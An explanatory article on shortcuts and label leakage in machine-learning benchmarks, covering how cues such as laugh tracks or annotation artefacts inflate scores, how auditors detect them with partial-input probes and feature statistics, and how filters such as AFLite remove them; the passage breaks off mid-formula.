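# Removing shortcuts from benchmark datasets, and what it does to reported model performance

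## What is a dataset shortcut, and how does one get into a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare machine-learning models. Each item, such as a sentence, photograph, video clip or multiple-choice exam question, has a label, which is the answer the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. A model's score reflects how often its answers match the labels, and people read the score as a measure of an ability, such as recognising sarcasm or reasoning about chemistry. A dataset shortcut is a pattern in the items that lets a model predict the right answer without that ability.

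Suppose a team collects 1,000 labelled sitcom clips to test whether models can recognise sarcasm. The team would usually split the clips at random into a training set of 800 and a test set of 200. The model learns to reproduce the labels on the training set, then has to label the test clips without seeing the answers. Because the test clips are new to the model, it can't label them correctly just by memorising the training set. Benchmarks for large language models often consist only of a test set, because those models have already been trained on much of the public web.

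The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, so 150 right out of 200 is 75%. Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. If only 20 of the 200 test clips are sarcastic, a model that answers "sincere" every time reaches 90%. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), a survey of errors in research that relies on machine learning, lists using accuracy on such unbalanced data among the recurring mistakes.

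F1 is harder to inflate that way. It combines precision (the share of flagged clips that are sarcastic) with recall (the share of sarcastic clips that the model flags), by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a set has 20 sarcastic clips and a model flags 10 clips, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53. The model that never flags anything gets 0. AUC applies to models that give each item a graded score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that the model ranks a random sarcastic clip above a random sincere one or, in a quiz, a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and ordering three of every four such pairs correctly gives 0.75.

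### Shortcuts and label leakage

In a hypothetical clip labeled "sarcastic", a man opens the oven, looks at a collapsed cake and says, "Well, that went beautifully." The studio audience laughs. A model is meant to reach the label by comparing his words with the cake or noticing his tone of voice, but it can also do so just by detecting the laughter.

Laughter is the cue here, the concrete feature that carries the shortcut. It is also label leakage, which is information in the input, the metadata or the training data that reveals the label and would be absent in real use. A real kitchen has no laugh track. The example is invented, but Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed the same problem in a sarcasm benchmark built from sitcoms, in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*. Some shortcuts involve no leakage in this sense. Grass is a good predictor of cows in photographs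 and will still be there when someone uses the model on a farm, but it stops working as a cue when the cow is on a beach.

Suppose half of the 200 test clips are sarcastic, and the audience laughs after 90 of the 100 sarcastic lines and 10 of the 100 sincere ones. A program that labels a clip sarcastic whenever it detects laughter, without processing any words, gets 180 clips right, an accuracy of 90%. A model that understands sarcasm well might also get 90%, so the score alone is not evidence that a model understands sarcasm. Randomly splitting the clips into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because laughter is linked to sarcasm about equally in both sets.

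The general term for a model's use of such a pattern, shortcut learning, goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many failures researchers had discussed under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect" (named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner), were one phenomenon. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

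"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates this with a toy experiment, in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons switched positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn the same way as the training set cannot show which of these rules the network learned, however large it is.

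Geirhos and colleagues reserve "shortcut" for the rule that a model learns and call the pattern in the data a "shortcut opportunity". Much writing on benchmarks uses "shortcut" for the pattern itself. That sense is more useful for cleaning a benchmark, because the maintainer can change the data but not the models that other people run on it.

### How the cues get in

Some cues are already in the source material, such as the laughter that television producers add to episodes that later become part of a dataset. Medical recordings can contain less obvious cues. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, took five collections of clinical speech, removed everything that a speech detector recognised as talking, and trained classifiers on what was left. On TORGO, which contains recordings of people with and without dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speech), the near-silent remainder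 gave an F1 of 0.90, against 0.82 for the full recordings with the same acoustic features. The features that weighed most in the TORGO predictions concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and the recording level as well as on the patient. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and a test set of one fifth of them is about three people, so the exact figures are unreliable. In one of the two Parkinson's collections, classifiers trained on the near-silent audio did clearly worse than those trained on the full recordings. Still, the disorder alone can't easily explain why classifiers on TORGO worked about as well without the speech.

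Cues also come from the choice of whom to sample. If one character in the sitcom is sarcastic in nine lines out of ten, a model can label most of her lines correctly by recognising her face. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others. The shortcut arises from pooling the hospitals' scans, even though each scan may be typical of its hospital.

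When people write the items in a benchmark, their habits become cues to the answers. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build a large dataset for this task, researchers gave paid online workers photo captions as premises and had them write one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. Workers in a hurry rely on formulas, such as using "sleeping" to contradict nearly any activity, or "nobody" to contradict nearly any caption with a person in it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called such regularities annotation artefacts, and found them strong enough for a simple program to guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. They traced some artefacts to the instructions,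 where a worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

Having a language model write the items does not solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in model-written items. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so the models may well share stock phrases.

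A model may not use a word even if that word predicts the label in its training data. In MultiNLI, another inference dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this figure alone doesn't show whether a model trained on the dataset relies on "never".

Wrong options can introduce shortcuts into a multiple-choice test, because the question writer starts with the right answer and then has to invent three wrong ones, usually with less care. Ermilov (2026) reports this problem in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, for which a language model wrote 505 questions from textbook chapters. In the first version, the right answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, so someone who knew no geology could have picked the longest option and scored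 about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The word "always" occurred 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" occurred 13 times, only in right ones. The prompt had included a rule about balanced length, but the longest option was the right one in two of its three sample questions. The content of the options can also give away the answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list with styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, where a test-taker might choose the can simply because it is the only drink.

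Datasets often include extra columns, such as names, identifiers and ratings recorded by the annotators. In the KDD Cup 2008, a contest on the early detection of breast cancer, the winning team found that the patient identifier helped to predict cancer, although an administrative number should carry no medical information. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues list this discovery first among the most important components of their solution. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. No statistical check settles whether a column like that is legitimate. The drug record is a good input for some purposes, and it takes knowledge of the field to see that it would not yet exist for a new patient who has not been diagnosed.

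The last route is overlap between the training and test sets, which can share speakers as well as duplicated items. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) re-ran published systems for recognising emotion in speech, once with a random split and once with every test speaker held out of training. On SAVEE, a corpus of four speakers, one system fell from 88% to 25%, where chance is about 14%. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute such falls to models memorising speakers, but a speaker's identity does not by itself give the label, because every actor in these corpora performs every emotion. A model can instead learn how a particular actor sounds when angry. Holding out one speaker of four also leaves only three to learn from, which would lower the score even of a system that used no shortcut. In addition, several of the original studies had made noisy or stretched copies of the recordings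 before splitting them, so versions of the same utterance could end up in both the training and test sets.

Some kinds of overlap matter more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) planted one leak at a time in 2,047 tabular datasets. Leaks that let a model memorise repeated rows raised AUC the most, by more than 0.07 at the extreme. The leak that textbooks usually warn about, computing averages for rescaling on the whole dataset instead of the training part, raised it by 0.005 at most.

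These kinds of leaks are common in published science. In the journal version of their survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. According to Roth, their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

### Contamination, wrong labels and faulty grading

Three other faults can distort a benchmark score, and people easily mistake them for shortcuts. Each calls for a different repair.

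Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate it with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key. They also apply the word to answers that a model finds during the test, for example on the web. Contaminated items may have no flaws of their own. Writing new items or keeping them secret addresses contamination but does not remove a shortcut, since a thousand new clips from the same sitcom would come with the same laughter. Overlap between a benchmark's own training and test sets is a borderline case, but the benchmark's makers can fix it by redoing the split, whereas they can't control what a company trains its model on.

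A wrong label is an error in a single item, so careful reading of that item can expose it. For example, Balepur and colleagues found a question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used multiple-choice exam MMLU, about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The recorded answer is "zero", but "does not change", which means the same thing, is listed as a wrong option. Reading individual items does not expose a shortcut because, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, an artefact does not make any particular example incorrect. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about a man in a park. The problem is how often "nobody" appears with one label across the dataset, so a reviewer could approve every item of a dataset that is full of shortcuts.

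With faulty grading, the item and label may both be fine, but the program that compares answers makes an error. For example, it rejects "one half" because the label is "0.5", or it accepts code that prints the expected output without computing it. To identify faulty grading, Angulo and colleagues ask whether something changes the information a system has about the answer, or only what the scorer does with an answer that is already fixed. The second case is faulty grading, and fixing it means changing the scorer.

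Some direct evidence suggests that repairing one fault in a benchmark leaves the others in place. Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on samples of MMLU and of MMLU-Redux, a revision that corrects labels, and found that average accuracy rose from 79% to 81%. The share of items they could find on the web, their stand-in for contamination, was 45% before and 44% after, and the share with shortcuts was 12% before and 13% after. Language models detected these faults and agreed only moderately with human annotators, so one-point differences mean little. Correcting labels tends to raise scores because right answers are no longer marked wrong, whereas removing a useful shortcut should lower them.

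Because of that fall, scores on a cleaned benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the original, even though the cleaned version is a better test of the ability. If last year's model scored 85% on the original clips and this year's scores 74% on the cleaned ones, nobody can tell which model is better at sarcasm without running last year's model on the cleaned clips, and that model may no longer be available. Gururangan and colleagues released subsets of the inference benchmarks without the easily guessed items and recommended using them alongside the originals. This keeps new results comparable with old ones, but every model then needs two scores.

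## How can an auditor tell that a benchmark gives its answers away?

An auditor can test a benchmark with a partial-input baseline, which withholds a part of each item that should be necessary for answering it and measures how well a probe predicts the labels from the rest. A probe is a model trained or prompted only to find out how predictable the labels are. Gururangan and colleagues hid half of every inference item from a classifier and classed the items it still labeled correctly as easily guessed.

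### Withholding part of the item

Online workers wrote SNLI, the Stanford inference dataset, from photo captions. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on a loading dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she isn't taking money for them. If the hypotheses don't give away the labels, a probe that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than a program that always gives the most common label.

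*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) divides the partial-input test into four steps. The auditor decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. If a benchmark has no training set, the auditor can train the model on some of the test items and score it on the rest.

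Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Given only the hypotheses, fastText labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. MultiNLI takes its premises from a wider range of sources, such as fiction and telephone calls. On that dataset, fastText labelled 53.9% of test items correctly in the same genres as the training data and 52.3% in other genres. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for about 35% of both.

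They then looked for words that occurred much more often with one label than with the others. In SNLI, "instrument" and "least" (as in "at least") indicated entailment, because workers had replaced "guitar" with "instrument" and exact numbers with vague ones. "Tall", "sad" and "favorite" indicated neutral, since an easy way to write a neutral hypothesis is to add a plausible detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. "Cat" indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Even the words most strongly tied to a label were fairly rare, so the probe must have used many of them. Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

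Gururangan and colleagues called the test items that the probe got right "easy" and the others "hard". They then re-ran three strong models of the time, trained on whole items. The best model scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's same-genre test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap suggests this, but some hard items may be hard for other reasons, such as ambiguity or a wrong label. Later models narrowed the gap without closing it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report that RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scored 91.7% on the full SNLI test set and 82.7% on the same hard items.

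Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found the same weakness in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They trained hypothesis-only probes on ten datasets, and on six the probes did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of these six, which other researchers had converted automatically from annotations of verbs and their arguments, the probe scored 86.6%, while the best published result for whole items was 80.6%. On the other four datasets, the probe always gave the most common label. That is weak evidence that those four were sound, because the probe may have had too little to learn from. They have about 10,000 items or fewer, while the six on which the probe succeeded have at least 25,000.

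Training a probe on the hypotheses alone works equally well on newer data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak had three language models write hypotheses from the instructions given to SNLI's workers. Probes trained only on these hypotheses reached 96% accuracy for GPT-4, 91% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral 7B, against 72% for human-written hypotheses. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, in a training set of 133,629 pairs. A probe trained on the human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human-written ones, so GPT-4 seems to have used the workers' formulas more consistently than the workers did.

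A high partial-input score shows that the part of the input given to the model predicts the label. A low score does not rule out a shortcut, as Feng and colleagues demonstrated with a rigged version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the pair revealed the label. For example, D in the hypothesis meant neutral if the premise contained A, but entailment if it contained C. Every code word occurred with all three labels. A model given only one sentence therefore learns nothing from the codes, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding language.

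Milder versions of this occur in real data. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only probe one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One such item combined the noun "camera" with a hypothesis about a crying boy. In the training captions, children near a camera are usually smiling, so "camera" and "crying" together suggest a contradiction, though neither word alone determines the label. Gururangan and colleagues had also noticed a cue of this kind in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With three equally common labels, such a hypothesis is an entailment about 96% of the time, but detecting the overlap requires the premise.

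### Testing one feature at a time

A partial-input score doesn't identify the cues responsible. To find them, an auditor can test features one by one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic for this:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items that contain the feature, p is the share of those items with a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature and the label were unrelated. Suppose a word occurs in 200 items of a dataset with three equally common labels, and 70% of those items are labeled as contradictions. Then p₀ is 1/3, the denominator is √(0.2222/200) = 0.0333, and z is 0.3667/0.0333, or 11. The gap between the observed share and one third is 11 times the typical gap due to chance.

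The formula accounts for how often the word occurs, which a ranking by p alone does not. A word that occurs only once has a p of 100% for some label but a z of just 1.4, while a word that occurs 20,000 times with a p of 36% has a z of 8. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found that the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which nobody would suspect. A high z is evidence that a link is real, but not that it is strong. Guessing from the word with a z of 8 would raise accuracy from 33% to 36% on the items where it occurs. In a very large dataset, even a slight bias in how people write will produce a high z, so auditors should report p and n with it.

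Testing many features also produces false alarms. A feature unrelated to the label has about a 1% chance of a z above 2.3. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so around 280 of them would pass that threshold for any given label even if no word were related to the label. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues started from a rate of 0.01, and dividing that by 28,000 raises the threshold to a z of about 5. The word in the first example still passes easily. A less strict method, false-discovery control, limits the expected share of false alarms among the features that pass.

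The formula can't show whether a correlation is a fault, because that depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Gardner and colleagues assume that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. This is easier to accept for inference than for film reviews, where "amazing" predicts a positive review because people use it to praise films. They reply that a competent reader knows the word can also occur in a negative review, so a test of understanding should control for it. But someone who only wants to sort real reviews has good reason to keep the correlation.

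The properties of an image file can also give answers away. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined benchmarks that pair a request with a photograph and test whether a model recognises danger in the scene. In the chat part of one of them, MSSBench, the unsafe photographs tend to be larger files. A rule that calls a scene unsafe if the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels was right in 82.3% of cases. Barrios and Barrios got the same accuracy when they chose the cutoff on half of the data and scored it on the other half. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better than the rule, with 88.4%. On a corrected subset that they released, the size rule fell to chance, though a classifier that used all the file metadata still had an AUC of 0.60. A score of about 80% on the original therefore isn't evidence of recognising danger, although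 these results don't show that the commercial models used image size.

### Combining many weak features

Testing features one at a time misses patterns made of several words. According to *HypoNLI*, SNLI hypotheses that contain "dog", then any one word, then "sleeping" are labelled as contradictions 97.5% of the time. A hypothesis-only probe that used such patterns scored 64.4%, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words.

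A simple classifier can combine thousands of features without anyone guessing the patterns in advance. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried this on 19 benchmarks for large language models, covering subjects such as legal reasoning, metaphor and moral judgement. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Most versions of the classifier used single words or word fragments as features, sometimes with adjacent pairs as well, and one used measures of readability and varied vocabulary. For each benchmark, they trained classifiers on one part of the items, chose the best version on a second part and scored it on a third.

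Pacchiardi and colleagues reported the results as Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), because the benchmarks have different numbers of options. Guessing gives a kappa of 0, perfect prediction gives 1, and 80% accuracy on questions with two equally likely options gives 0.6. Kappa exceeded 0.2, the usual threshold for slight but detectable agreement, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It was consistently above 0.6 on two of them, a test of whether a bill is relevant to a company's lobbying and a test of spatial inference. A classifier that adds up word counts can't do legal or spatial reasoning, so those labels must be partly predictable without such reasoning.

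Each of the 19 benchmarks offers the same options on every question, such as yes and no, so a classifier can link words directly to an option. When the options differ from question to question, the auditor has to compare features of the options instead, such as their relative length.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked for signs that language models use these cues. They compared the accuracy of 44 models from 11 families on the items that the simple classifier got right and on those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable items, but after correction for multiple tests the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.1. Several of the other families had only two models, tested on as few as five benchmarks, so the lack of a clear effect there is weak evidence that those models don't use the cues. The researchers acknowledge that the predictable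 items may also just be easier, which a comparison between two groups of different items can't rule out.

### Changing the cue and watching the prediction

Finding a cue doesn't show that a model uses it, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out for hypothesis-only probes. The most direct test is to remove or move the cue, leave everything else in place, and see whether the same model's answers change.

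In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind to a given peptide, a short piece of protein. With the output of five biology tools, the model had an AUC of 0.81, while a version without the tools was at chance. But one tool's output included a file name containing the catalogue number of a protein structure, and a simple classifier could partly predict binding from fragments of that number. When Liu and colleagues replaced the catalogue numbers with a placeholder and re-ran the same model, its AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level.

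Any deletion might lower a model's performance, so an intervention needs a control. Liu and colleagues separately deleted the peptide's sequence, and the AUC stayed at 0.82. This rules out the explanation that deletions in general lower the model's performance. It is also strong evidence that the model was not predicting whether the peptide binds, since that should require the peptide's sequence.

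An ordinary probe would have missed this cue. A classifier trained on the combined output of all five tools did no better than chance, because text from the other four hid the cue. On the output of the tool with the cue alone, the AUC was 0.64, and it fell steadily as Liu and colleagues added the other tools' output back. Auditors should therefore probe each field separately as well as the whole input.

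Moving a cue can be more informative than deleting it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The makers of one benchmark had planted an error in each run, and in one group of 311 runs the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. The rule "choose the last step with reasoning" was right in 310 of them. Xu and Gao then moved the cue by filling the later steps with plausible reasoning, and left the error where it was. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. A classifier that scored each step in isolation, and so could not use the cue, also lost 9 points, so the new text alone could explain losses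 of about that size.

The fine-tuned models moved at most 8.4% of the relevant answers to the new last step with reasoning. The fall in accuracy showed that the models depended on the cue, but an auditor who counted only the answers that followed it would have concluded that they didn't.

All of these interventions start from a cue that someone already suspects. Some auditors instead have a language model read the items and flag shortcuts directly. UNMASK, a system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, uses the model only to propose surface patterns, which it then tests. The model receives the items without their labels and writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any item. UNMASK runs every pattern on the dataset and keeps those that occur with one label more often than chance allows, controlling for false discoveries and requiring the link to hold again on held-out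 items. A language model then rewrites items to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier under test becomes clearly less confident in the label that the pattern predicts, UNMASK counts the pattern as a cue that the classifier uses.

The language model's 625 suggestions for MultiNLI contained 172 distinct patterns, and Ravuru and Srivastava tested the ten highest-scoring. The edits confirmed nine for BERT, a language model from 2018, and six for RoBERTa. BERT used three contradiction cues that RoBERTa did not, so an audit of one model doesn't show which cues another relies on. The edits did not confirm the pattern with the strongest link to a label ("always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis) for either model. The test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect, because the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions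 and removing it lowered confidence by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation words, which was a confirmed pattern.

In film reviews, UNMASK found many words that predicted the label but confirmed none of them as a shortcut. This is the right result, because replacing one negative word in a review that remains negative should not change a good classifier's answer. However, the method can't find cues that nobody can write as a line of code, such as writing style, and its edits may change more than the intended pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava checked a sample of 100 accepted edits and found that six had changed the correct label.

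### An order for the checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, because each can expose a fault that would make the later ones harder to interpret.

1. Score some trivial strategies with the benchmark's own metric, such as always giving the most common label. In one of Xu and Gao's benchmarks, the task is to name the faulty agents in a group. Blaming every agent gets an F1 of 49%, almost level with GPT-4.1's 50%. When only an exactly correct set counts, the scores are 1.5% and 20.7%.
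2. Test everything that isn't content: file sizes, identifiers, the order of the items, and which source each item came from. This takes minutes and needs no language model.
3. Run single-feature tests on half of the items, with a correction for the number of features, and repeat the significant ones on the other half.
4. Train partial-input probes on each field separately, then on combinations of fields. A simple word-based classifier comes first because its weights show which words matter. A pretrained language model can then pick up subtler cues.
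5. Read items that contain the cues, preferably with someone who knows the field, and decide which cues are a legitimate part of the task. A maintainer who only wants to repair the dataset can stop here, since a cue that today's models ignore may still help tomorrow's.
6. To make a claim about a particular model, remove or move the cue, make a control edit of similar size, and compare the changes in accuracy.

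If a benchmark passes these checks, that shows only that it lacks the cues they can detect. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark of structured decisions, reports results from word-based probes and states that they cover only specific shortcuts. In one of its tasks, judging whether an AI system's call to a software tool is valid, a rule that checks only the call's format still gets 91.7% of the items right.

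## What are the ways of removing a shortcut?

The simplest way to remove a shortcut is to cut out the cue and leave the rest of the item alone, for instance by muting the laughter after a sarcastic line. Many cues can't be removed this way. Deleting "nobody" from a hypothesis changes its meaning and perhaps its label, and if the cue is that short hypotheses tend to be entailments, there is no single word to delete. Maintainers then have to work on the dataset as a whole. They can delete items, replace wrong options, add mirrored items, redraw the split between training and test sets, or keep the data and correct the score.

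### Deleting predictable items

Gururangan and colleagues made their hard subsets by running one probe once and removing the items it got right. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) repeats this many times with many small probes. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WINOGRANDE*, a test of common sense modelled on the older Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical problem from the older test, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the model has to decide what "it" refers to. Each problem has a twin that differs by a word or so. Here the twin replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

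Experts wrote the 273 original problems, and by 2019 language models scored around 90% on a variant of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were using word patterns. They paid online workers to write 77,000 new problems in pairs, and kept the 53,000 that other workers answered correctly, judged unambiguous, and could not solve when shown only the few words around the pronoun. They then used an algorithm called AFLite to filter the remaining problems.

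1. Fine-tune a language model (here RoBERTa) on 6,000 items and discard those items. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the item.
2. Draw 10,000 items at random, train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding, and apply it to all the items outside the draw.
3. Repeat step 2 with new random draws until there are 64 classifiers.
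4. Compute each item's predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among those made while the item was outside the draw.
5. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, but never an item that scores below 0.75.
6. Go back to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75, or when too few items remain to train on.

In the first round, an average item is left out of the training set for about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 45 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, its score is 0.9, and AFLite deletes the item if that score is among the 500 highest. The method takes little compute because the embeddings never change and linear classifiers are quick to train. Earlier adversarial filters had to retrain a neural network in every round.

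AFLite cut the 47,000 items to 12,282. In one pair it deleted, both sentences say that William climbs only beginners' walls and Jason climbs advanced ones. One sentence gives the reason that "he" is very weak (William), and the other that "he" is very strong (Jason). A model can solve both by matching "weak" to the person described unfavourably and "strong" to the person described favourably. No single word predicts the answer, so a filter based on word counts tends to miss such pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared a word-based filter with AFLite by measuring how far apart items with different answers lay in the embeddings, on a scale where 0 means no separation. The separation was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after deleting items at random, 2.42 after the word-based filter and 0.12 after AFLite. However, AFLite had used the same embeddings to choose which items to delete, so a large fall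 on this measure was to be expected.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, against 94.0% for people and 50% for guessing, but it needed the full training set of about 41,000 items, including those that AFLite had filtered out. It reached 74.7% with 10,234 training items, but was at chance with only the 9,248 filtered ones. RoBERTa therefore learned something from the filtered-out items that also worked on the filtered test set. Either this was the shortcut, which AFLite had failed to remove from the test set, or it was common sense, in which case AFLite had deleted good items. The filter also left about a third of the remaining problems without a twin, which weakens a safeguard, because twins keep most words equally common with both answers.

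Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite more widely in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, starting with artificial data in which they had planted a shortcut. The items were points arranged in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, and three quarters of the points also carried extra numbers that revealed the label. AFLite removed the planted shortcut and left most of the real task intact. On the version with the widest gap between the circles, a linear classifier's score fell from 83.5% to 50.7% after filtering, while the score of a more flexible classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

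They then filtered SNLI and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As a control, they trained the same models on random samples as large as the filtered training sets.

| Benchmark and test-taker | All training data | Random sample of equal size | Filtered by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa with the hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
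| SNLI, people | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

The control shows that less training data explains about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost on SNLI, and about 6 of the 21 that EfficientNet-B7 lost on ImageNet. It can't show how much of the rest is due to shortcuts, because AFLite's score measures only how predictable an item is. In the artificial data, a linear classifier could succeed only by using the planted numbers, but some SNLI items are predictable just because they are easy. AFLite deleted one in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is that a man smiles. From ImageNet it deleted pictures of monarch butterflies in similar, typical poses and kept more varied ones, such as a picture of a cocoon. The ten-point fall in human accuracy on SNLI also suggests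 that the filter removed easy items as well as items with shortcuts, which Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation.

How far scores fall also depends on the filter. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on SNLI when the filter used embeddings from an older and weaker model, 71.4% with embeddings from BERT, and 62.6% with its own, so such a filter may be unfair to the model that supplies the embeddings. Repeating the filtering also affects the score. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%.

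Better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from test sets that other researchers built independently. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 182,000. One of the outside test sets, HANS, contains items whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets them wrong. On the three kinds of such items, RoBERTa scored 94%, 46% and 39% after training on the filtered set, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI and 57%, 20% and 14% after training on a random 182,000 items. The 39% figure varied a lot between runs. On seven other categories of test item, the model trained on filtered data scored between 2.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the one trained on all of SNLI.

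For images, the harm from losing data outweighed the benefit of filtering. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% after training on the 40% of ImageNet that the filter kept, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40%. It scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

Giving training items different weights avoids throwing data away. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only probe and took p, the probability it gave to each item's correct label. Each item then counted in training with the weight

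w = 1 / ((1 − ε)p + ε)

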